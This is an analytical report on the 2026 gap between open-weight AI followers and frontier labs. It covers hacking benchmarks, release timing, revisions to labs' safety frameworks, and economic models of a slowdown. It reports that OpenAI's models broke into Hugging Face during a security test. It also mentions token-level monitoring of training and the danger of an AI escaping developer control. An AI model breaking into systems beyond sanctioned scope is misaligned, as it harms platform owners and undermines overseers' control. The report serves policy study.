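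A developer can publish weights and still be careful. It can remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model has less dangerous ability to unlock. In research by AISI, EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, this was more than ten times as effective at resisting malicious retraining as defences added after training. The developer can also release the model in stages, let auditors test what the model could do after tampering, or decide not to publish a model it considers too dangerous.

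Moonshot did some of this for K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company removed hacking-related data from both the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions, but it still did better than K3.

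Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a weak standard for a follower, because it would allow Moonshot to release weights with any cyber capability the leaders' models already have, including those the leaders keep behind safeguards.

A careless developer can also keep its weights closed, as xAI did when it released Grok 4, in the same summer that the company got a D for safety. A closed model with poor safeguards may do a lot of harm, but its developer can improve the safeguards later, perhaps because a government or a court insists. A model with strong dangerous abilities, little filtering and open weights is worse because nobody can correct it after release.

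### What defenders can do with the time

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same ability without safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine reported in *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expected this work to produce a rush of software updates and advised organisations to get ready to install them, starting with the systems most exposed to the internet.

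In June 2026 the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026), from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, warned that AI would transform hacking within months. They told organisations to install updates faster, disconnect systems that don't need to be online, replace software that no longer gets updates, limit who can reach critical systems, and rehearse their response to a break-in. They also recommended using AI to find weaknesses and spot unusual activity. The agencies acknowledged that none of this advice is new.

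Whether a few months is enough depends on how quickly an organisation can fix its systems. Suppose a leader's model finds a flaw today and an unguarded model can find it some months later. If the organisation needs longer than that lag to fix the flaw, its system is exposed for the difference. A phone that gets its update within a month is fixed in time whether the lag is eight months (the middle of AISI's earlier range) or five and a half (the middle of the newer one). A factory control system that takes a year to update would be exposed for four months in the first case and six and a half in the second. Software that nobody maintains will never get the update, so its owner has to isolate or replace it.

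This calculation is optimistic, because attackers can find flaws in other ways. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) warned that it was "no longer safe" to assume attackers would be many months behind the frontier. Researchers had already used cheap open-weight models to reproduce many of Mythos Preview's techniques for finding flaws. Uren went further in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, arguing that the debate about restricting Mythos no longer mattered because of progress in open-weight models.

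The test results don't support going that far. Finding a flaw is only part of an attack, and K3 could not turn any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench into a full takeover, even though it was told where they were. The restriction on Mythos Preview therefore probably did gain some time. ASD's advice is still sensible for planning, since an organisation loses much less by preparing too early than by preparing too late.

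Other leading developers can also shorten part of the window. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, weeks after Mythos Preview had done so in three of ten, and that defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. GPT-5.5 ended the period in which only Anthropic's partners had such an ability. But it was a closed model that OpenAI could monitor, and criminals still had to get past OpenAI's safeguards to use it.

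Followers' models can also help defenders. ASD says organisations don't need the most advanced AI to improve their security, because widely available models can find and fix weaknesses if other software coordinates them well. Moonshot similarly argues that open weights let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. These checks help most where somebody has the time and authority to act on the results.

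### The jump in April 2026

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest increases in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI warned in July that its estimate of four to seven months did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat this jump.

Like the lags in general ability, this lag only describes the past. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro matched models from February 2026 or earlier, before the jump. The next match could take much longer if the jump depended on a lot of computing power, or come sooner if it depended on a method as easy to copy as reasoning was in 2024.

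K3's July results could support either expectation. It had completed The Last Ones once, but it achieved no takeovers, compared with an average of 20, which suggested that it was still far from the new level at building attacks. The leaders had also kept improving. CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57% on ExploitBench, well below the 76% that the top American models averaged in late July, although the two sets of results may not be exactly comparable.

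The first good evidence came in December. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Moonshot's model with Anthropic's, released in June, on three new ranges with stronger defences. The two models performed about equally well, and neither completed the hardest range. Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro in November, about five months after Mythos 5 and seven months after Mythos Preview. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed roughly the same.

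So followers seem to have matched the April jump about as quickly as they matched earlier progress, even though Moonshot had tried to make its model worse at hacking. But this comparison covers only two models on three ranges, and it doesn't show whether K3.1 Pro has caught up at building attacks on software like Chrome, where K3 was furthest behind.

A steady lag also becomes more dangerous as the leaders improve. In June 2026, the best open-weight model at hacking typically got about a third of the way through The Last Ones, a hacking test with no defenders. By November, anyone with enough hardware could run a model that matched Mythos 5 on better-protected networks.

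## How followers affect when leaders release and how much they test first

A follower that never takes the lead could still make the leaders less careful, but the evidence for this is mixed. In the best-supported case of a leader releasing earlier, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in response to pressure from Google, another leader. Less cautious followers have mostly affected what leaders charge, what they give away and how they word their safety rules.

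### How the pressure could work

A follower can win customers by charging less for a model slightly behind the leader's. Axios reported that Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8, and argued that it threatened American companies' prices, their valuations and the case for spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. A leader can respond by cutting its prices or by releasing something the follower can't match, and the second option gives it a reason to release early.

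Investors can add to the pressure. On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. A company that needs to raise money after a shock like that has a reason to show it is still ahead.

Governments can slow the leaders' releases by tightening control over access to their models, or speed them up by promoting adoption. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, described officials wondering how tightly to control access to the best American models and how to get more of the world to use American AI. In June 2026 the US government had slowed releases by restricting Claude Fable 5, and according to the Future of Life Institute, similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

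A leader may also decide that holding back is pointless once a rival has released the same ability without safeguards. Suppose a criminal can get a dangerous ability from the rival's model with probability *r* and from the leader's with probability *s*, independently. The chance of getting it from at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*).

If the rival doesn't have the ability, *r* is zero, and loosening safeguards enough to raise *s* from 10% to 50% adds 40 percentage points to the total. If *r* is 90%, the same change adds only four points, taking the total from 91% to 95%.

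This reasoning fails if the leader's model is better than the rival's, because the criminal can then get something from it that the rival can't supply. It also fails when every developer relies on it. If two developers each pose a 50% risk, the combined risk is 75%. If one cut its own risk to 10%, the combined risk would fall only to 55%, but if both did, it would fall to 19%.

### What would count as evidence

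Leaders release models so often that a release soon after a rival's is, by itself, almost no evidence that the rival prompted it. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Fable 5 in June 2026, a new model took first place on the ECI every 44 days on average. On a random day in that period, there was a 48% chance that another model would take first place within three weeks.

Evidence that a rival's release affected a company's timing is better when the company had already made its plan public. It is strong if the company then changes the date and cites the rival as the reason. Stated reasons should still be treated with some caution, because a company may use a rival as an excuse or deny a connection to avoid looking rattled.

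Shortened testing would be more worrying than a changed release date, but outsiders rarely know how long a company had planned to test. Changes to safety rules are much easier to check, though a rule that allows a company to lower its safeguards doesn't show that it has done so.

| Trigger | Response | Interval | Evidence that the trigger caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, Jan 2025 (less cautious follower) | OpenAI's chief executive promises earlier releases | 7 days | Strong, as he was replying to R1 |
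| DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI releases o3-mini | 11 days | Very weak, as OpenAI had already announced the timing |
| DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI releases gpt-oss, an open-weight model | 197 days | Moderate for the decision to publish weights, none for haste |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mar 2025 (leader) | OpenAI releases o3 separately after saying it would not | About 3 weeks | Weak to moderate, as OpenAI gave other reasons |
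| Gemini 3 Pro, Nov 2025 (leader) | OpenAI declares a "code red" | 13 days | Strong |
| Gemini 3 Pro | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 | 23 days | Moderate, as OpenAI disputes a report that it moved the date |
| Kimi K3, Jul 2026 (less cautious follower) | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5 | 8 days | Very weak, as observers already expected the model |
| Kimi K3 | OpenAI pauses some work on its next model | 22 days | None, and the change goes the other way |

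### DeepSeek-R1

On the day Nvidia's shares fell, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 impressive for its price and wrote that "we will pull up some releases". Companies rarely admit so directly that a rival, in this case a less cautious one, has changed their timetable.

OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, four days later, but neither R1 nor Altman's promise seems to have brought the release forward. OpenAI had said in December that it planned to release the model around the end of January. On 17 January, three days before R1 came out, Altman thanked the outside safety researchers who had tested o3-mini and said that it would ship in about two weeks. It came out exactly two weeks later. R1 can't have shortened the outside tests, because they were already done.

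R1 probably affected who could use o3-mini and how much of its reasoning they saw. On 23 January Altman announced that free ChatGPT users would get the model. On 6 February OpenAI began showing users a fuller version of the model's reasoning, as DeepSeek already did with R1.

Deep research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports, is more likely to have been released early. OpenAI launched it on 2 February and published its safety report 23 days later, though the company said it had tested the tool before launch. OpenAI never identified the releases it had brought forward, so the connection to R1 is a guess.

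R1 also seems to have led OpenAI to reconsider open weights. On 31 January Altman wrote that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about this. OpenAI announced plans for an open-weight model in March and released gpt-oss on 5 August. Meta and Alibaba were publishing strong open-weight models before R1, so R1 was probably not the only cause.

OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss twice, the second time to run more safety tests, because it couldn't take the weights back once they were released. In its testing, it trained a copy of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The copy was still less capable in those fields than o3, which OpenAI had already released as a closed model.

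OpenAI also compared the copy with other companies' open-weight models and found that it might add slightly, but not substantially, to the biological ability already available. OpenAI cited these results as part of its reason for going ahead. Followers had therefore made the release easier to justify, on the argument that holding back achieves less once others have released, though OpenAI at least tested whether that argument applied to its model.

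### Google's models and the "code red"

Gemini 3 Pro took first place on the ECI on 18 November 2025. In a memo to staff on 1 December, Altman declared a "code red", told them to focus on improving ChatGPT, and postponed other work, including advertising. GPT-5.2 came out ten days later.

The memo leaves little doubt that Google's progress changed OpenAI's priorities, but its effect on GPT-5.2's release date is less certain. The Verge reported that OpenAI had planned to release the model later in December and moved it forward because of Google. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the extra resources had helped but were not the reason the model came out that week, and OpenAI had been working on it for many months. If The Verge was right, the pressure moved the release by a few weeks at most. Neither account shows that OpenAI cut its safety tests.

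Something similar may have happened that spring. In February 2025 Altman had said that OpenAI would build o3 into GPT-5 instead of releasing it separately. In early April, soon after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, he changed the plan, and OpenAI released o3 on 16 April. He said that combining everything in GPT-5 was harder than expected and that OpenAI could make GPT-5 better by taking longer. That may well be true, but OpenAI had also just lost first place to Google, which it regained with o3.

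### Kimi K3 and the weeks that followed

Kimi K3 can't have triggered the releases of the two models people most often compared it with. As scaling01 noted, GPT-5.6 Sol came out seven days before Kimi K3, and Claude Fable 5 came out 37 days before.

Claude Opus 5 came out after K3, on 24 July 2026, but Axios's report on K3's launch had already listed it among the systems that American companies were building. Anthropic could have brought the release forward by a few days, but there is no good evidence that it did. Although one analyst told Axios that K3 would set off a "code red" somewhere, OpenAI's most visible change over the next few weeks was to slow down.

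On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the company's highest risk category for hacking (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). It paused some work on Astra and delayed the wider release, according to *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026). On 18 August it announced a broader slowdown. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning on models it meant to release and put its largest training run on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that it had also moved resources to safety.

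OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons: Astra's hacking ability, and the fact that OpenAI's own models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. Neither reason concerned competitors. According to 智东西's *突发！OpenAI下一代模型Astra项目生变* (2026), Altman said that the industry would eventually need a shared safety standard and that OpenAI would act alone until one existed.

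OpenAI also introduced monitoring that samples every token a model processes and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. Constantin reported that it increased the computing needed by about 20%. If that applied to all of OpenAI's training, and better algorithms cut the computing needed sixfold each year, the monitoring would delay OpenAI by 12 × log 1.2 / log 6, or about 1.2 months. That delay matters between leaders who are weeks apart, but it is small compared with the four to eight months by which most less cautious developers trail.

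OpenAI slowed down at a bad time commercially. Anthropic's Fable 5 was in first place on the ECI, and K3 had just brought the followers closer. OpenAI later wrote in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) that the pause hurt it competitively. But the pause was short, and GPT-6 Astra was on the market by 23 October, 11 weeks after the first announcement. OpenAI also had its reputation to protect after the break-in, so the episode doesn't show how it would have behaved without a public embarrassment.

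The leaders' caution may have helped make K3 look closer to the frontier. scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models because they were unsure what the government would let them release.

The cases offer more evidence that leaders change release dates under pressure from each other than under pressure from careless followers. One likely reason is that leaders lose first place to one another. Google had overtaken OpenAI before the code red, whereas neither R1 nor K3 overtook the leaders on the ECI. But nearly all the cases are responses by OpenAI, whose plans Altman often announces on social media. Anthropic and Google may have reacted to followers in ways outsiders couldn't see.

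### Mythos Preview as a counterexample

A leader can hold back a valuable model despite close competition, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. The Future of Life Institute reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, for as little as $50 a run. Anthropic gave only selected partners access to it for two months before releasing Fable 5 to the public.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5, whose hacking ability was similar to Mythos Preview's, on 23 April. Anthropic still waited another 47 days and added safeguards, rather than releasing Mythos Preview to the public immediately. This suggests that leaders don't always stop holding back as soon as a rival catches up.

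This is only a partial test of whether careless rivals make leaders less careful. GPT-5.5 had its own safeguards, so Anthropic's safeguards still served a purpose. None of the less cautious developers had matched Mythos Preview at the time, so Anthropic didn't have to decide whether to keep safeguards on an ability that criminals could already get elsewhere.

### Time spent on testing

The most direct evidence of shortened testing comes from an April 2025 Financial Times report, in which eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said the company had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to examine its most powerful models from months to days. Some testers had less than a week with o3. One person who took part in GPT-4's six months of testing said testers had found some of the model's dangerous abilities only after two months.

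OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well. A few days later, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said that automated tests could "keep up with this faster cadence", alongside slower investigations by experts. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) described OpenAI as relying more on automation to speed up product development.

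OpenAI's reply is partly convincing, because a computer can run thousands of known tests overnight, so fewer days need not mean fewer tests. But automated tests mostly measure abilities that people have already thought to look for, and experience with GPT-4 suggests that others can take months to find. METR also wrote that it had tested o3 before release in a relatively short time. Outside testing therefore probably became less thorough with o3, though OpenAI's own testing may not have.

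The Financial Times attributed the hurry to competition with Meta, Google and xAI. Meta and xAI are less cautious developers, so this is better evidence for the effect of such rivals than any of the release dates. But it doesn't separate their influence from Google's, and OpenAI retook the lead from Google with o3.

The evidence from 2026 is less specific. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI disclosed that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. That leaves a gap in the testing, but it doesn't show that the tests became shorter. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had in July disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this, saying the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

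Rapid progress can also make testing less useful, even if no company cuts it short. Anthropic (2026) supported a large laboratory study of whether its models could help people do dangerous biology. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the results arrive. A company could fix this only by delaying its next model or finding a faster test.

### OpenAI's rule about less careful rivals

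Less cautious rivals have had a clearer effect on the leaders' written rules. OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model that reaches the High threshold could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model that reaches the Critical threshold could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards while developing it.

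Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has allowed the company to lower its safeguards in an area if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must then judge that lowering its safeguards "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards at "a level more protective than the other AI developer".

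Fortune (2025) reported that the clause attracted criticism as soon as OpenAI published it. The last condition is easy to meet if the other developer has almost no safeguards. The condition about overall risk is stricter, but it gets easier to meet the more danger the rival's model adds to the world, as in the example where *r* was 90%.

Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions under the framework in a less conspicuous way. When the company's Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI doesn't have to announce how much this affected a decision, so the group could accept weaker safeguards because of a rival without OpenAI formally using the clause.

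OpenAI is not known to have used the clause, although it may already have had grounds to. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, has a tier for models that can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, which is close to the meaning of High capability in hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro might qualify, because it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on defended networks. OpenAI would have to decide whether Moonshot's removal of hacking data from the model's training counted as comparable protection.

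In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, but it gave Astra and the break-in as the reasons. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that Astra had met the Critical threshold for hacking and needed stronger safeguards.

### Anthropic's revised policy

Anthropic went further than OpenAI by dropping, on 24 February 2026, its commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place. It had made that commitment in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

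The commitment had always had exceptions, which Williams and Freund traced through earlier versions of the policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. A later version let Anthropic lower its protections whenever another company passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. While doing so, Anthropic would press the US government to regulate.

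Before the 2026 revision, Anthropic started with strong future protections that it could weaken if rivals were careless. It now starts with weaker ones and promises to strengthen them if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. The revision did not lower any protections already in place.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that one company's caution can't keep the world safe. If a careful developer paused while others continued, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

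Anthropic's other reasons were that it had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that some of the strongest protections might be impossible for one company to build. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger expensive protections or a pause.

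The current policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on what rivals do and apply only to "highly capable" models. These are models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that help to dramatically accelerate AI progress.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. This promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their protections, and to delay until it does. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any better protection a competitor has introduced at a similar cost, but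 does not promise to delay until it has done so.

Anthropic is not known to have delayed a model under either of the first two promises. The first is unlikely to require a delay because of its wording. Leading companies have usually matched one another within weeks or a few months, so another leader would probably "soon" have a similar model even if every less cautious developer were years behind.

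Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears, in which the least careful developers set the pace, "has not yet arisen". Since 2023, less cautious developers have indeed followed closely without taking a clear lead. Anthropic therefore made the revision in response to a forecast. If Anthropic paused now, the competitor most likely to pass it would be OpenAI or Google, both of which are among the more cautious developers.

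### Whether the new rules are honest or just weaker

The Future of Life Institute panel described the weakened pause pledges at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as "moving the goalposts", according to Axios. One of the panel's experts thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The panel wanted companies to keep their pause commitments whatever competitors did, since letting each company justify doing less by citing its competitors encourages all of them to do less.

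Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision at Anthropic, replied to this kind of objection in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. But he accepted that people could easily have got the impression that the policy was binding.

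Williams and Freund at first disliked the revision but came to see it more favourably. They thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about a pledge than to leave one in place that it probably wouldn't follow, and they valued the new public reports on risk. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules without publishing more in return.

The panel is right that the new rules give outsiders less to hold the companies to. A company that breaks a clear promise to pause damages its reputation, but one that publishes a report admitting to high risk and then carries on may do its reputation little harm. Anthropic's argument about collective action is also sound, but it supports lobbying for regulation at least as well as it supports dropping the pledge, and Williams and Freund thought Anthropic's lobbying efforts fell short of what its argument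 implies.

The written rules were a poor guide to what the companies did in 2026. Anthropic removed references to hacking from its policy in February, yet six weeks later it withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability. OpenAI's rules had a clause that might have helped it justify weaker safeguards, but it paused work on Astra and added stronger ones.

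## What would happen to the gap if the leaders slowed down

In September 2026 the heads of several leading companies said the industry should deliberately slow the growth of frontier capabilities so that safety work can keep up. OpenAI had already slowed down on its own for a few weeks that summer. A longer slowdown would give followers more time to catch up, but people disagree about whether they would.

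One prediction is that followers would keep going and overtake the leaders, leaving the frontier to developers who test less. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the investor Marc Andreessen, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Tyler Cowen have made versions of the argument that a rival would press ahead. The opposite prediction is that followers would slow down too, because much of their progress comes from the leaders. mtslive noticed that some people claim both that China would overtake a slower United States and that Chinese models owe their progress to American ones. If Chinese progress does depend on American progress, slowing the American companies might slow everyone, with no need for a treaty, though mtslive called this speculation.

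The followers' current lag of roughly four to eight months doesn't show whether they would overtake the leaders during a slowdown or only catch up. Two followers could each be six months behind for different reasons. One might do all its own research but have started later, while the other might copy each of the leader's advances after six months and invent nothing. If the leader stopped, the independent follower would catch up in six months and then pull ahead, while the copier would catch up and stop. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore argue that people planning a slowdown should instead ask what the gap would look like during one.

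### A simple model of the gap

A toy model shows what the answer depends on. Its numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Suppose the leader advances at *G* index points a year. The follower advances at its own rate *g*, from its own research, chips and data, plus *k* times its gap behind the leader, since a follower that is further behind has more to learn. If *x* is the gap, it changes at the rate

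d*x*/d*t* = *G* − *g* − *kx*

and settles at *x* = (*G* − *g*)/*k*, where both developers move at the same speed.

With *G* = 20, *g* = 8 and *k* = 1.5, the gap settles at 8 points. The follower then gains 20 points a year, 8 on its own and 12 by learning from the leader. It trails by 8/20 of a year, or 4.8 months.

If the leader halves its pace to 10 points a year, the gap gradually shrinks towards (10 − 8)/1.5, or 1.3 points, and the follower slows to 10 points a year as well. Both predictions are then partly right, because the follower slows down and also nearly catches up. The gap would still be 4.5 points after six months and 2.8 after a year.

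If the leader stops altogether, the follower passes it after ln(1 + *kx*/*g*)/*k* years, where *x* is the initial gap. That is ln(2.5)/1.5 = 0.61 years, or about seven months. This is longer than the 4.8-month lag because the follower slows down as it gets closer and has less to learn.

The result depends heavily on *g*. The table varies *g* and adjusts *k* to keep the present gap at 8 points, so the followers in all five rows look identical today.

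| Follower's own rate, *g* | *k* | Share of its progress learned from the leader | If the leader halves its pace | If the leader stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 100% | Gap settles at 4 points | Never overtaken |
| 2 | 2.25 | 90% | Gap settles at 3.6 points | Overtaken after 12 months |
| 8 | 1.5 | 60% | Gap settles at 1.3 points | Overtaken after 7 months |
| 14 | 0.75 | 30% | Overtaken after 15 months | Overtaken after 6 months |
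| 20 | 0 | 0% | Overtaken after 10 months | Overtaken after 5 months |

In this model, a leader that slows down stays ahead as long as it still moves at least as fast as the follower would alone. To keep a lasting gap, it has to move faster than that. With *g* = 8 and *k* = 1.5, the leader has to advance 8 + 1.5 × 4 = 14 points a year to keep a gap of 4 points, so it could slow by only 30%.

The model also treats everything the leader knows as public, but followers learn mostly from what leaders release or publish. mtslive pointed out that leaders could release new abilities more slowly without slowing their internal research as much. That might preserve the lead, but it would do little about the dangers of the research itself, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control.

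### How fast followers could move alone

tilmanr and Schaeffer divide the sources of Chinese capability into homegrown ones (domestic computing power, talent and data) and ones derived from the United States. They count smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning staff and the use of American models in research as American-derived.

Their division does not quite match *g* and *k*. Smuggled chips come from the United States but would work just as well if American companies slowed down, so they belong in *g*. Distillation belongs in *k*, because a follower gains less from a teacher it has almost matched. tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves particular attention because it may matter a lot and leaders can act to limit it. Estimates of distillation's share of the followers' recent gains range from very little to most.

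The tenfold shortage of computing power that Epoch AI described points to a low *g* for Chinese companies. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic similarly argues that Chinese companies have world-class talent but too little computing power, and that they have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in export controls and distilling American models.

The Chinese entrepreneur 祁 (2026) also expects followers to have to rely more on their own computing power, data and training methods, arguing in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* that American companies are trying to limit how far their abilities spread. The best Chinese model on Artificial Analysis' index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 in early December, compared with 12 points behind the leader in late October. The gap could have widened because followers learned less from the leaders or because the leaders progressed faster, and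 祁 suspects that AI's growing role in building new AI is the more important cause. Part of the change is due to timing, since the leaders had released new models and Moonshot had not.

The closest thing to a real test was the year after GPT-4's release, when the frontier hardly moved. DeepSeek and Meta got close to the leaders by mid-2024, but none of the less cautious developers took the lead. This fits a low *g*. However, the leaders were still working on their next models, and the followers now have much more money and experience, so the episode is weak evidence about a slowdown in 2027.

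xAI and Meta are a separate case, because export controls do not limit their supply of chips. If only the most cautious companies slowed down, xAI or Meta might overtake them before any Chinese company did, and so might another leader that declined to join. A law that covered every American developer would remove that danger but leave the question about China.

### The published models of 2026

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, uses the same basic equation as the toy model. The paper follows a leading country and a follower from when AI automates machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader takes 18 months to get through this period at full speed. The follower's own research speeds up as it gets more chips and better models, and it also closes 10.6% of its gap each month by learning from the leader.

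Gan took two judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: that the follower is six months behind, and that it would need about 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. Together they imply how much the follower depends on the leader. If *u* is the follower's progress from the leader divided by its progress from its own research, then at constant speeds

catch-up time / present lag = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*)/*u*

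A ratio of two requires *u* to be about 3.9, which means the follower gets 80% of its progress from the leader. Gan's full model gives 81%. This estimate is based on judgments rather than measurement, and it is sensitive to them. With the same 12-month catch-up time, a four-month lag would imply a share of 94%, and an eight-month lag 58%.

Because Gan's follower depends so much on the leader, the leader can slow down a lot and stay ahead. At the same capability, the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed. The leader could cut capability research from 50% of its computing power to 0.86% and never lose its lead. At 0.5%, it would lose the lead after about 20 months.

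The figures in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) imply that the follower depends much less on the leader. Parrack, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The Chinese company's own research would therefore run at about 53% of the leader's speed. In the toy model, starting from the same 8-point gap, a leader that halved its pace would stay 3.4 points ahead if Gan's 13% is right, but would lose its lead after about two and a half years if Parrack's 53% is right. Neither figure is well established, and the difference between them affects the result more than any recent change in the lag.

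Gan also shows why a pause gets riskier with time. If both countries stop but keep installing chips, the follower could secretly resume and catch up more quickly the longer the pause has lasted. Catching up would take 12 months if it resumed at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. The leader therefore has less time to notice and respond, although the visible gap hasn't changed. In Gan's example, an agreement is worth its monitoring costs to both countries for 18.9 months. Halving those costs extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling them rules out an agreement from the start. The example uses invented values for what winning is worth to each country, so the direction of these results is more reliable than the dates.

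Fudenberg and Koh assume that the follower learns nothing from the leader and can move as fast as the leader's top speed, so a leader that slows for long enough always loses its lead. It may still choose to slow down. In their "pacing profile", the follower races while the leader advances a chosen distance beyond what safety knowledge can handle, then pauses until safety knowledge or the follower catches up. Once the follower is level with the leader, they hold back together because both fear a disaster.

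In one example, safety knowledge advances at half the firms' top speed and the leader has a small head start. If the follower will hold back after catching up, the leader is willing to give up its head start. If the follower will keep racing, the leader earns about 1.5% less by slowing down first than by racing immediately, so it races. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the leader cannot reach the safer one just by slowing down.

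Two thresholds for λ, the risk of disaster from racing, determine which equilibria exist. Let *s* be the speed of safety knowledge as a share of top speed, α the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's capability lowers them. Pacing is an equilibrium if λ is at least (1 − *s*)(α − β), and racing stops being one if λ exceeds (1 − *s*)α. In the example, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1 and λ is 0.9, so both pacing and racing are equilibria. Faster safety research lowers both thresholds, which makes restraint easier to sustain as well as more useful.

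The firms in the model agree on how large the risk is. A less cautious developer might think the danger was exaggerated, and would then keep racing after it caught up. Secrecy also makes pacing harder to sustain. When firms deploy models some time after building them, a firm that breaks a pacing arrangement can build a larger lead before its rival finds out. At intermediate levels of risk, a long enough delay makes pacing unsustainable.

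*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also by Gan, models three equal companies with no foreign follower. When they race, they make as much progress in 18 months as they would in 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power goes to capability research. Gan attributes most of the rush to the prize for arriving first. If one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way. If every company published its findings immediately, they would all slow to the common pace, because nobody could get ahead. In practice, companies publish late, and publication also helps foreign rivals.

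| Model | Competitors | Follower learns from the leader? | Main result for a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agreements Have a Clock* | A leading country and one six months behind | Yes, 81% of its progress at first | A leader that stops keeps its lead for 12 months |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Two firms with the same top speed | No | A leader may slow down and let its rival catch up if both will then hold back |
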